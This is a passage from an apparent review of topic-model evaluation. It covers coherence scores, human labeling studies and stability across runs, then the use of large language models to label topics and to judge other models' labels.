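According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Hoyle and colleagues asked whether this had happened to coherence scores, and the history of the field makes it plausible. For years, researchers relied on NPMI as the main evidence of quality when they designed neural models, chose settings and published results. None of the forty papers had a human evaluation that could have shown when a higher score no longer meant a better topic. D-VAE's obscure vocabulary is also the kind of result we would expect under Goodhart's law, since a model can raise its NPMI with rare words that mean little to most readers.

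But the experiment did not test this explanation directly. Hoyle and colleagues used NPMI to choose the settings of all three models, including LDA, and did not compare them with models chosen another way. Their theoretical worry about embeddings does not explain the result either. ETM builds its topics from embeddings and so should have benefited most, but it had the lowest NPMI of the three. D-VAE had the highest and does not rely on embeddings.

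Some of the scores' faults also appear when nobody is trying to raise the score. NPMI's formula favors rare words whether or not researchers try to increase it, and C_v did badly on the ordinary LDA topics that Xing and colleagues tested. Conversely, when Mimno and colleagues built a model in 2011 to raise their own score, the score still predicted which topics experts would call bad.

Most of these findings have a simpler explanation. Researchers had checked the scores on a limited range of topics, mostly from LDA, and then relied on them for topics with rarer words and higher scores than any in the original tests. The scores could have failed there even if nobody had optimized them. Years of choosing models by NPMI probably worsened the problem by favoring models that produce such topics. To separate the two effects, researchers could train many versions of the same model, choose some at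 random and others for their high NPMI, and have people judge both groups. If Goodhart's law is at work, NPMI should match human judgments less closely in the high-NPMI group, even after allowing for that group's narrower range of scores.

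## Whether people agree on a label and whether it fits the documents

Outside computer science, most researchers who fit a topic model want names for its topics. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* reviews 50 applied papers from 2019 to 2022, in fields from medicine to history. In 94 percent of them, researchers used the model to find categories for people to read, and about two thirds of those papers gave the topics readable labels. In 64 percent, researchers also used the topic proportions to describe individual documents. Readers of papers with labeled topics depend on the labels being right, but coherence scores and the intrusion tests of 2009 do not involve labels.

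### Four experts and 780 topics

Earlier studies had asked people whether they thought they could label a topic. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, asked people to write the labels. They took 123,629 tweets with the hashtag #Auspol, which Australians use to discuss politics, and prepared four versions of the text that differed in which hashtags and account names they kept. They fitted LDA and MetaLDA to each version. MetaLDA is a variant for short texts that uses word embeddings and lets topics differ widely in size. For the labeling task they used three of the versions and models with 10, 20, 40 and 60 topics, which gave 390 topics per method. Four experts from across the political spectrum saw each topic's top ten words and wrote a label, or "NA" if they could not think of one, for a total of 3,120 answers.

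Researchers had used the word "interpretable" in several senses, and Doogan and Buntine turned four of them into propositions that they could test:

- People can easily label the topic from its words.
- Different people give it the same label.
- People can easily label the documents that belong to it.
- The words describe those documents.

They added a fifth proposition, that coherence scores should agree with one another if they all measure interpretability. But NPMI and C_v did not agree, with an average correlation between −0.25 and 0.25, depending on the model and the version of the tweets. Part of the reason may be that Doogan and Buntine used Röder and colleagues' software, which squared NPMI values until 2022. The reference corpus also mattered. Average NPMI was highest with 60 topics when the word counts came from Wikipedia, and with 10 topics when they came from Australian news articles.

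Doogan and Buntine conclude that no coherence score predicted how many of the experts could label a topic. The experts could not label the topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", although it had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60. Names of colors often occur together in text without sharing a subject. The correlations in the paper's appendix are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In models with 60 topics, the correlation between NPMI and the number of experts who named a topic was 0.34 to 0.41 for MetaLDA, but only −0.17 to 0.10 for LDA.

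In LDA models with 20 topics, a simpler measure, the effective number of words in a topic, correlated more strongly with the number of experts who named the topic than any coherence score did. The effective number of words is the exponential of the entropy of a topic's word probabilities, so a topic spread evenly over 200 words has an effective number of 200. The correlations were −0.81, −0.59 and −0.51 on the three versions of the tweets, so fewer experts tended to name topics that were spread over many words. The relationship weakened to about −0.2 with 60 topics, and there was no consistent pattern for MetaLDA.

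Agreement between the experts was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.25 and 0.40 for models with 10 or 20 topics and between 0.45 and 0.58 for those with 60. The experts said that smaller topics were often easier to label. This makes sense, because a topic covers about 12,000 tweets on average in a model with 10 topics and only about 2,000 in one with 60. Coherence scores did not predict agreement, and some of them fell as the number of topics rose. An analyst who used NPMI based on news articles to choose the number of topics would have chosen 10, although the experts agreed more on the labels when there were 60.

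### A coherent topic with a false label

Experts who see the same ten words from a topic can agree on a name that is wrong for the documents. In Doogan and Buntine's study, two experts checked for this by reading the 30 most representative tweets for each of 60 LDA topics and 60 MetaLDA topics. They labeled every tweet, then agreed on a label for each topic's set. Doogan and Buntine scored how closely this label matched the label based on the topic's words.

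Some sets of tweets had no common subject. In MetaLDA, the experts could not label the three largest topics or the three smallest. Other topics got two reasonable labels that did not match:

| Top words | Label from the words | Label from the tweets |
|---|---|---|
| law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation | Gun control | Foreign interference act |
| house, free, property, home, rent, pay, live, buy, move, money | Cost of living | Politician's rental property |
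| health, drug, care, test, medical, doctor, access, alcohol, live, death | Addiction help | Legalization of drugs |

The third topic would pass both of the tests described so far, even though its label is wrong. A word-intrusion item might consist of "health, drug, care, test, medical" and the intruder "coal". Nearly everyone would choose "coal", so model precision would be close to 1. In topic intrusion, people would see a tweet about legalizing drugs and accept a word list that includes "drug" and "health". Both results would be correct, because the topic's words belong together and the topic suits its documents. But an analyst who used the label would report that many Australians were tweeting about help for addicts, when they were arguing about drug laws.

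The second topic's label is instead too broad, because the tweets concern one politician's property and not the cost of living in general. If the story broke during the study period, a chart of this topic could appear to show a sudden rise in economic hardship.

Doogan and Buntine describe these topics as coherent, although their NPMI values, between 0.07 and 0.08, would be low for newspaper topics. Across all 60 topics, the correlation between Wikipedia-based NPMI and the match between the two labels was −0.22 for LDA and 0.15 for MetaLDA, neither clearly different from zero. NPMI based on the tweets themselves had higher correlations, 0.34 and 0.39. The study includes so many correlations that a few would look significant by chance, but the correlation with tweet-based NPMI appears in both models. It is also plausible, since Wikipedia reflects how people use "gun" and "control" in general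 rather than on #Auspol.

### Consensus with the documents

Morstatter and Liu proposed a way to check broad labels against documents without having anyone read them. They used collections that already had categories. Yahoo had filed its news articles under sports, business or entertainment, and the authors of the European research abstracts had chosen life sciences, physical sciences, or social sciences and humanities. Workers saw the top 20 words of an LDA topic and chose one of the three categories or "no topic matched". The study then compared their answers with the categories of the documents in which the topic occurred:

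consensus = 1 − JS / log₂(number of categories + 1)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. It is the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of each distribution from the average of the two. It is 0 if the distributions are identical.

The following figures are for an invented topic whose documents are half life sciences and half physical sciences.

| Workers' answers | JS | Consensus |
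|---|---|---|
| Half life sciences, half physical sciences | 0 | 1 |
| All life sciences | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| All social sciences and humanities | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the worst possible result, because the divergence between two distributions cannot exceed 1 with base-2 logarithms. Scores therefore range from 0.5 to 1.

In the first row, the workers disagree and still get a perfect score. The same answers would count against the topic under Doogan and Buntine's measure of agreement. Morstatter and Liu wanted to find topics that mix two subjects, which they call chimera topics. A split among the workers is accurate for these topics, because if they all agreed, the top words would reflect only half of the documents.

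The two collections gave 185 topics each. A randomly chosen worker's answer matched the category of a randomly chosen portion of the topic's text 58 percent of the time for news and 40 percent for research abstracts. Even perfect consensus would not give 100 percent, because when a topic mixes categories, both the workers' answers and the categories of its text vary. But workers also answered "no topic matched" 14 percent of the time for news and 27 percent for research, where many of the words were technical.

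Their answers to lists of random words are more worrying. For the ten random lists from the research abstracts, 57 percent of answers were the correct one, "no topic matched". For the ten from Yahoo News, only 12 percent were correct, and 43 percent were "sports". Morstatter and Liu suggest that a single word like "football" can be enough to make people see a sports topic. Analysts who name topics from word lists face the same temptation, usually without a "no topic matched" option.

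Consensus also correlated more strongly than model precision with NPMI computed from the collections' own documents. The correlations were 0.77 for research topics and 0.67 for news, compared with −0.56 and 0.19 for model precision. This fits the finding that NPMI based on the tweets was the better guide to whether labels matched. However, the same table gives a correlation of exactly 1.000 between model precision and a dictionary-based measure, which is hardly possible with real answers, so its other figures need caution. The categories are also so broad that "addiction help" and "legalization of drugs" would both fall under "politics", and consensus would not detect the difference.

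### How the display affects the label

People might write better labels if they saw more than a plain list of words. In *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding*, Smith, Lee and colleagues (2017) compared four displays: a word list, a word list with bars, a word cloud and a network graph. One group of participants labeled topics using these displays. A second group then looked at the topics' documents and chose the labels that described them best from options that included automatically generated labels.

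All four displays led to labels of similar quality. People understood the simple displays faster, but the complex ones revealed phrases, such as "supreme court", that a list splits into separate words. The automatic labels did worse than the ones people wrote. Mei and colleagues had found the same in 2007, but here the raters compared the labels with documents, so this result is more relevant to whether the labels were true.

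The lack of a difference between displays suggests that displaying the same words differently does little to improve the label, though reading the documents may help more.

### Picking out the wrong label

Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, tested this with planted labels. They fitted a model with 100 topics to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. In a version of word intrusion with sets of four words, workers found the intruder nearly 85 percent of the time, so the topics were mostly coherent. The three then independently labeled the topics from each topic's top words and 50 representative posts. They chose 20 topics on which their labels were most consistent, ten about domestic policy and ten about the military and foreign affairs. Research assistants labeled the same topics from the words alone.

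| Label after reading posts | Label from words alone |
|---|---|
| Equal pay for women | Working class |
| Student loan/debt | Economy |
| Healthcare/reproductive rights | Planned Parenthood |
| Military sexual assault | Military affairs |
| International trade | Manufacturing |

The top ten words of the third topic are "health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare", none of which points to reproductive rights. Ying and colleagues explain that if female senators use this topic more than male senators, the conclusion depends on whether a reader thinks the topic is about healthcare or reproductive rights.

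In label intrusion, the first of their two tasks, a worker reads a post and sees four labels. Three belong to the post's most probable topics among the ten domestic ones, and the worker has to pick out the fourth, the intruder. This catches labels that don't fit the documents. If a post about equal pay is labeled "working class", a worker may well pick that label as the intruder, even though the topic's words form a coherent set.

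In the second task, optimal label, the worker chooses the best of four labels for a post, only one of which belongs to the post's most probable topic. This task is especially good at catching labels that are too vague to separate one topic from another. For example, "economy" fits a post about student loans, but a worker could easily choose "government spending" or "banking" instead. Word intrusion cannot detect vague labels because it tests one topic at a time and never shows the topic's label.

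Each task also had an easy and a hard version. The wrong labels all came from other domestic topics in the hard version, but could also come from the military and foreign topics in the easy one. For label intrusion, the intruder came from 7 domestic labels in the hard version and from those 7 plus 10 military or foreign labels in the easy one. Workers completed 500 items for each combination of task, version and set of labels, and then Ying and colleagues repeated the whole procedure.

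The labels written after reading posts did better than the others in both tasks, and the ranking was the same in the repetition. Workers were also much more accurate in the easy version, so a set of labels can be good enough to separate domestic from military posts but not healthcare from drug abuse. With 500 items and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. This is precise enough to compare sets of labels, but a single label's score is much less certain because each of the ten domestic labels is the correct answer in only about 50 items.

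A low score may mean that the label is wrong or that the model assigned the post to the wrong topic, and the answers alone do not show which. A high score does not prove that the label fits, because workers only compare the labels they are given. If a tweet about drug laws appeared with "addiction help", "gun control", "cost of living" and "climate change", most people would choose "addiction help". The false label would pass unless "drug laws" was also an option. Doogan and Buntine's experts found the error because they wrote their own label after reading the tweets.

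Ying and colleagues also warn against letting workers choose the labels. People who see one document tend to favor a label that fits it closely, even if the topic is broader.

Researchers can also choose the labels before fitting the model. In *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020), they first supply keywords for the concepts they want to measure. In a test adapted from Ying and colleagues, workers saw the labels together with the sets of words. The keyword model's topics generally matched their labels better than those of a version of LDA, and were no less coherent. The method only works for concepts that researchers already have in mind, so it gives up some of the discovery that makes topic models attractive.

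### Good topics in the wrong documents

A label can be right for a topic and still mislead if the model assigns the topic to the wrong documents. Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, built a model to show how much the quality of topics can differ from the quality of their assignment to documents. They sorted word embeddings into 100 clusters without looking at the documents and treated each cluster as a topic, such as "river, creek, lake, rivers, dam, tributary, lakes, reservoir, tributaries, creeks". The model then set each document's topic proportions by how similar the document's average embedding was to each cluster.

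They compared this with LDA, the correlated topic model, an early neural model, and a variant of LDA that accounts for words repeating within a document. One test was topic intrusion, in which a random guess is right one time in four. In another, people rated from 0 to 3 how well the model's most probable topic fitted a document. The first number in each cell is for Associated Press news, and the second is for the British National Corpus, a mixture of books, letters and other texts.

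| Model | NPMI | Found the planted topic | Rating of top topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 1.26 / 1.01 |
| Correlated topic model | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.96 / 1.02 |
| LDA with repeated words | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Neural model | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.46 |
| Word clusters | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.66 |

The word clusters had the highest coherence on both collections, but people rated their fit to the documents far below LDA's. Anyone could label the river cluster correctly, but an analyst who used that label to say which articles were about rivers would make mistakes. The neural model did about as badly as guessing in the first test, although its NPMI was close to the correlated topic model's.

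Topic log odds, the original score for topic intrusion, would have obscured the problem. The word-cluster model gives all topics nearly equal proportions, so a wrong answer barely lowers the score. If the planted topic has a proportion of 0.0098 and someone chooses one with 0.0105, the answer scores ln(0.0098/0.0105), or −0.07. The word clusters therefore had the best scores, −0.12 and −0.10, compared with −0.78 and −1.84 for LDA. Bhatia and colleagues recommend using the share of correct answers instead.

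Raters gave even LDA's most probable topic an average score of little more than 1 out of 3. They saw word lists, not labels, and a short list may be hard to match to a whole article. But many applied papers describe a document by its leading topic, and these ratings suggest that such descriptions are often only loosely right.

*Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) applies the check to individual words. People see a short passage with one word underlined and choose which of five topics best fits that word. The options include the topic the model chose and the document's three most probable other topics, so knowing roughly what the document is about is not enough to find the answer.

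### Whether a second run gives the same topics

A label also loses much of its value if its topic disappears when someone fits the model again. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* compares this problem to an old concern in content analysis, where a person who codes the same texts twice should get the same result. The study fitted LDA and four neural models ten times each, with different settings, to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills. It matched the topics from each pair of runs and measured the distance between their ranked word lists, giving more weight to the top words. It did the same for each topic's ranking of the documents. A distance of 0 means identical rankings.

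The study also compared the topics with categories that people had given the documents, 279 for Wikipedia and 114 for the bills. Each document went to its most probable topic. The score is high if a topic's documents mostly share a category and a category's documents mostly share a topic. These are the results for 50 topics and the larger of two vocabularies, with Wikipedia first and the bills second:

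| Model | Distance between word lists | Distance between document rankings | Match with human categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Scholar | 0.54 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.48 / 0.34 |
| Scholar with knowledge distillation | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.35 |
| D-VAE | 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.41 |

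LDA's word lists were by far the most stable, and its topics matched the human categories best, though two neural models came close on Wikipedia. No model could get a matching score of 1, because 50 topics cannot separate 279 categories. Using the same sensible settings for every run helped the neural models, but LDA was still more stable and matched the categories better in most comparisons.

A topic's words can change between runs without the topic needing a new label. In one LDA run, a weather topic began "storm, tropical, hurricane, winds", and in the least similar run it began "tropical, storm, depression, hurricane". D-VAE's version changed from "tropical, mph, storm, hurricane" to "tropical, cyclone, extratropical, dvorak". The label "tropical storms" would fit all four lists, although fewer people could infer it from the last one.

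The document rankings are a bigger problem for labels. Even LDA's rankings had distances of 0.70 and 0.80, so the documents at the top of a topic changed a great deal from run to run, while its top words changed much less. Some of this change may be harmless, because hundreds of articles can fit a topic about equally well, and small differences then decide their order. But an analyst who checks a label by reading the top 30 documents may be reading a different 30 after the next run. The study also grouped similar topics from all ten runs and averaged them, and the result matched the human categories better than the median run did in 97 percent of comparisons.

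### Treating the label as a hypothesis

Applied researchers have a good reply to much of this. Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart argued in 2013 that confidence in a topic has to come from checks made after fitting the model, and summed up their advice as "validate, validate, validate". On this view, a label is a hypothesis about the documents. A word list that suggests "addiction help" does no harm if the analyst then reads the tweets and changes the label.

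According to Ying and colleagues, early users of topic models in political science checked their labels by reading the documents most strongly associated with each topic, then testing predictions that should hold if the label was right. Grimmer, for example, showed in 2010 that senators mentioned an issue more often in their press releases when they chaired a committee responsible for it. Researchers can also check whether a topic rises after relevant events or agrees with another measure of the same thing. A topic about help for addicts should rise after news about treatment services, and one about legalization should rise after debates over drug laws. Such checks can expose a false label even if nobody has thought of the right one.

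Researchers seldom show readers these checks, which weakens the reply. Ying and colleagues examined 20 articles that used topic models in three leading political science journals between 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed word lists, and more than half offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Only five reported a check designed for their own topics, and one of those compared just 2 of its 450 topics with outside events. The researchers may have read many documents without reporting it, but readers can't tell whether they did or only glanced at the words. Wishful thinking can also affect the choice of label, since the person who names a topic often has a theory that one name would support.

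Some later studies also check topics against the documents. *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025) reports a word-intrusion test of topics from the comment sections of five news sites, with average accuracies between 58 and 72 percent, and a separate test in which people chose the topic that best described a comment. Others check labels only against the topic's keywords. For *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026), two annotators reviewed every label that a language model had written and corrected those that did not fit the keywords. This check removes labels that misdescribe the keywords, but the label "addiction help" would probably have passed it, because the evidence against that label was in the tweets, not the keywords.

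## Large language models as labelers and judges

A large language model can read a topic's top words and some of its documents, then write a name for the topic. Most earlier labelers chose from existing phrases, and the network that Alokaili and colleagues trained to write labels was given only the top words. Reading the documents can correct a mistaken impression from the words. For example, a language model that read the tweets in the Twitter topic that experts mislabeled "addiction help" might notice that they were about drug laws.

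### From documents to a label

The usual procedure starts with topics from an ordinary topic model, or with clusters of documents that have similar embeddings. It then goes as follows:

1. A program picks examples for each topic, such as its 15 most probable words and seven documents in which it is prominent.
2. A prompt gives these examples to the language model and asks for a label, often with a short description.
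3. The program compares the finished labels and merges duplicates, sometimes with the language model's help.

The examples in the prompt affect how specific the label is. If the model is given only posts about student loans, "economy" is an acceptable name. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a prompt that also includes examples from just outside the cluster and asks for a name and description that clearly exclude them. If one of those outside examples were a post about banking, "economy" would be too broad.

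The merging step is necessary because most programs label one cluster at a time. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) points out that a label can suit its own cluster and still duplicate another label, or be too vague to identify the cluster. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a program that started with 80,000 clusters of short tags, removed about 17,000 incoherent ones, labeled the rest and merged those with nearly the same meaning. But *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) warns that a language model with limited context may merge unrelated topics or change how fine-grained the topics are.

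Some researchers have people check the labels before using them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models proposed themes for doctors' questions, and experts edited the themes before a model applied them to every question.

### Topics that start with a name

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) represents topics with written labels and descriptions instead of word distributions. The program gives GPT-4 one document at a time, together with a list of topics that initially contains two examples written by a person. GPT-4 either assigns the document to a topic on the list or adds a new one, with a label and a one-sentence description. After about 1,000 documents, the program finds pairs of topics with similar embeddings and asks GPT-4 to merge those that are duplicates. It also drops topics that came up only a few times.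 A cheaper model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then assigns topics to the remaining documents and supports each assignment with a quotation.

Pham and colleagues compared TopicGPT's topics with human categories for Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, TopicGPT scored 0.74 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on the bills. LDA with the same number of topics scored 0.64 and 0.52. LDA assigned an article about a music festival in a Chicago park to a topic beginning "city, building, area", while TopicGPT assigned it to "Music & Performing Arts".

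Three people also counted how many topics were too broad, too narrow, repeated or missing compared with the human categories. The table shows each count as a percentage of topics, with the number of topics in parentheses.

| Collection | LDA | TopicGPT before merging and removal | TopicGPT afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62 (31) | 40 (31) | 30 (22) |
| Bills | 80 (79) | 70 (79) | 32 (24) |

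On the bills, most of the improvement came from shortening the list of topics. This also removed "Culture", which appeared in only 23 of 32,661 bills, but a researcher might need it.

The quotations make an assignment easier to check, but a quotation about a topic doesn't show that the topic is the document's main subject.

### Language models take the tests

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the same word-intrusion and rating tasks that people had done in Hoyle and colleagues' 2021 experiment. The table shows rank correlations with the human results for 300 topics. The last column shows how well groups of people agreed with each other.

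| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT in 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

ChatGPT's ratings matched people's almost as closely as possible, given how much people disagreed with each other. In word intrusion tests, ChatGPT found 72.2 percent of the intruders and people found 71.2 percent, but they often succeeded on different topics. Comparing only the averages would therefore make ChatGPT seem a better substitute for people than it was.

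Stammbach and colleagues also tried using documents to choose the number of topics. ChatGPT read the first 50 words of each of a topic's ten most probable documents and labeled each document separately. If most of the ten got the same label, the topic counted as pure. Across 20 LDA models of Wikipedia, average purity correlated at 0.72 with how well the topics matched human categories, both broad and specific. ChatGPT's ratings of the topics' words correlated at −0.38 for broad categories and 0.03 for specific ones. On congressional bills, the two methods did about equally well.

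Stammbach and colleagues inspected 180 of the document labels and found 94 percent reasonable. Of the other 11, six were too broad or too narrow, three did not describe the document, and two were summaries instead of labels.

These results are for a 2023 model. Newer models may well do better, but researchers do not always check. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) uses both word-based tests on three collections. The correlation between the language model's ratings and NPMI was 0.55 on one collection and −0.34 on another. Without human judgments of the same topics, nobody can tell which measure to rely on when the two conflict.

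*LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests topics and their assignment to documents together. For each document, the topic model's topic proportions and word probabilities give a list of ten likely words. A language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the document and suggests five keywords. The simplest score is the number of words the two lists share, divided by 15. Other versions use embeddings to credit words with similar meanings. For a question about formatting a disc, LDA's list began "drive, disk", and Llama's keywords included "formatting", "driver" and "disc".

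Three people also supplied keywords for 200 documents. For one neural topic model, replacing their keywords with Llama's changed the least affected score by 3 percent on newsgroup posts and 15 percent on short encyclopedia entries. On a separate collection, scores based on human keywords and scores based on the language model's keywords correlated at 0.50 to 0.68. The method therefore seems better at estimating a model's average quality than at judging single documents. Yang and colleagues recommend using it alongside other measures, because a topic model designed to score well could pick up the language model's biases.

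### Inferring a category and applying it

Unlike these tests, *ProxAnn* has judges name a topic and then use the name. Hoyle and colleagues had people read 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and write a label for the category. The participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well seven other documents fitted their category, and ranked those documents by how representative they were. At least four people judged each of 48 topics from Wikipedia and the congressional bills. Six language models did the same tasks, except that they ranked documents by comparing two at a time.

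To test whether a model could replace a human annotator, the study left out one annotator at a time and compared how closely the model and that annotator agreed with the rest. The probability that GPT-4o mini agreed at least as closely as the annotator was 0.56 for fit and 0.68 for ranking on Wikipedia, and 0.65 and 0.71 on the bills. Several open models did about as well, but Llama 3.1 8B did much worse, with a probability of 0.22 for fit on Wikipedia.

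A language model can more easily do as well as a typical annotator when the annotators disagree. On Wikipedia, the annotators' agreement about fit (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the topic model. On the bills, it was 0.31 to 0.37, so the language models' higher probabilities there do not mean they understood the bills better. Agreement reached 0.80 when people judged clusters made from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task itself was clear enough.

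Judging which topics were good remained hard. Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model on Wikipedia, had a rank correlation with people's results for single topics of 0.48 there and 0.22 on the bills. Both figures are slightly better than one person's agreement with the others. Hoyle and colleagues also point out that the model stands in for one annotator. Disagreement among several people about a category often means that the topic is bad, and an analyst with only one judge doesn't get that warning.

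### What people still add

Whether labels from a language model help people understand a collection is a separate matter. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, asked 120 people questions that required them to combine information from many documents. Participants answered once from their own knowledge and again with the help of one of four tools:

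- LDA, which showed them lists of words.
- TopicGPT.
- LLooM, which has a language model extract key sentences, clusters them, and has the model name the clusters.
- BASS, in which the user creates the topics. It picks documents to read and suggests three labels for each, which the user can accept, change or replace. A classifier then extends the user's labels to the other documents.

Half of the participants worked with congressional bills and half with 2,000 science fiction summaries that a language model had written for the study. Independent raters preferred the answers of BASS users on both collections. On the bills, they also preferred the answers of TopicGPT and LLooM users to those of LDA users. But similarity to reference answers differed significantly between tools only for science fiction. With 15 people per group, small differences are uncertain.

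TopicGPT did badly on the science fiction, producing one general topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. Li and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked GPT-4 to guess each collection's topics without showing it any documents. More than 95 percent of its guesses for the bills were among the human categories, but none of its guesses for the science fiction were. Good results on a familiar collection may therefore depend heavily on what the model already knows.

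Human help also mattered more on the unfamiliar science fiction collection. BASS users accepted 93 percent of the suggested topics for the bills but only 62 percent for science fiction. They had to label only about 50 documents, though many complained about the effort.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps when policy experts analyzed interviews about AI policy in India. GPT-4 proposed 22 topics for four interviews. Two experts started from these topics, two worked without them, and all four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, including "policing and surveillance", which the experts firmly defended. Another of the five, "civil society advocacy", had a coverage of 16 percent in these interviews, although the paper describes the missing topics as rare.

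Newer models may find more of these topics, but a person still has to decide which distinctions matter for the research.

### When one model approves another's label

Researchers often check a language model's labels with another language model, which is quick. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) supports its labels with agreement between models from different companies and a rough inspection of about 200 labels. In *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), three models checked 660 topics that TopicGPT had assigned to programmers' questions and flagged 13.6 percent. The objection is that such checks are circular, since models learn from similar text and a second model may approve a label because it would have made the same mistake.

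If the second model shares the first model's misreadings, its approval rate can be higher even though it is a much worse check. Suppose that 20 out of 100 labels are false, and that the second model approves every true label. If it rejects 90 percent of the false ones, it approves 82 labels, two of them false. If it instead shares the first model's misreading in half of the false cases and rejects 90 percent of the rest, it approves 91 labels, 11 of them false.

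Some evidence suggests that models share labeling habits. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people and models mark which of 20 themes appeared in conversations about COVID-19 vaccination. Against the majority vote of five people, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44, but the two models scored 0.62 against each other. Agreement between the models therefore overstated their agreement with people. This doesn't prove that the models made the same mistakes, because people also disagreed with one another, and random variation in people's answers lowers the first two scores.

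The best reply is to have people and models judge the same items. Besides the studies above, researchers have done this with several kinds of text:

- On social media posts, *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) reports that two experts accepted about 90 percent of a language model's themes for Bluesky posts. They saw the theme before judging it, which is easier on the model than asking them to choose one themselves.
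- On requests for advice, *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used 25 narrow topic tags. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 between two people, who did not see the model's tags, and 0.55 and 0.57 between each person and the model.
- On religious radio, GPT-4.1 and people agreed on at least one topic for 83 percent of segments. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) recommends the labels for describing the whole collection, but treats those of single segments as approximate.
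- On corporate reviews, *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) reports high agreement between people and a language model about whether labels fit their topics.

Models that only approved each other's wording would not agree with people this well, so these results answer the strongest version of the objection. But they don't justify trusting a model on every collection. *ProxAnn* used English texts and crowdworkers. Hoyle and colleagues do not expect its results to carry over directly to other languages, and they leave open how well models agree with experts.

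A judge should also reject bad labels. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) used a panel of five judges to assess labels for real clusters of physics papers and for clusters of unrelated papers. The panel accepted 73 percent of the labels for real clusters and none of the others. Tests like this catch judges that approve everything. A harder test would use labels that are nearly right, such as "addiction help" for tweets about drug laws.

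### Why a fluent label is hard to doubt

A topic's word list often contains clues to a problem that the label hides. One topic from the congressional bills in *ProxAnn* has the words "act, consumer, credit, employee, card". The language model called it "Labor and Employment Legislation", and two people wrote similar labels. A third wrote "Individual Protection Laws", which also covers consumers. A reader who sees only the model's label has no reason to ask what credit cards have to do with employment. Readers may also assume that a specific label is based on specific evidence.

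Experiments confirm that people readily adopt a model's suggestions. In the second part of Choi and colleagues' study, each expert assigned topics to one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.72 with suggestions and 0.44 without, and it was higher with suggestions for all four interviews. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. The size of the effect is uncertain with only four experts, but Schroeder and colleagues found the same pattern with 410 people. Majorities chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had marked in the New York conversations when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they did, even if the suggestions were labeled as coming from AI. People felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

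Showing people a model's suggested labels can change a study's conclusions. People found "basing decisions on data" to be a reason for vaccination in 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. Suggestions can also make the model look better than it is. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues compared it with people who had seen its answers, so this kind of human review doesn't answer the circularity objection well.

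Some of the suggestions people adopted were probably right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports that a language model found correct examples that annotators had missed. The two experiments did not compare fluent labels with lists of words, so they do not show how much of the effect is due to fluency.

Other evidence suggests that some people do rely on fluent text without checking it. In the study by Li and colleagues, 13 percent of the people who used TopicGPT on the bills copied its topic descriptions word for word into their answers. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who briefly used a literature review tool highly trusted its AI summaries without further checks, and suggests that fluent, confident text may make checking feel less necessary.

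One precaution is to show annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own, as *WhoSaidIt* did. For topics, an analyst could read the documents and write a label before seeing the model's, then go back to the documents when the two labels differ.

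## Intrusion tests on the features of neural networks

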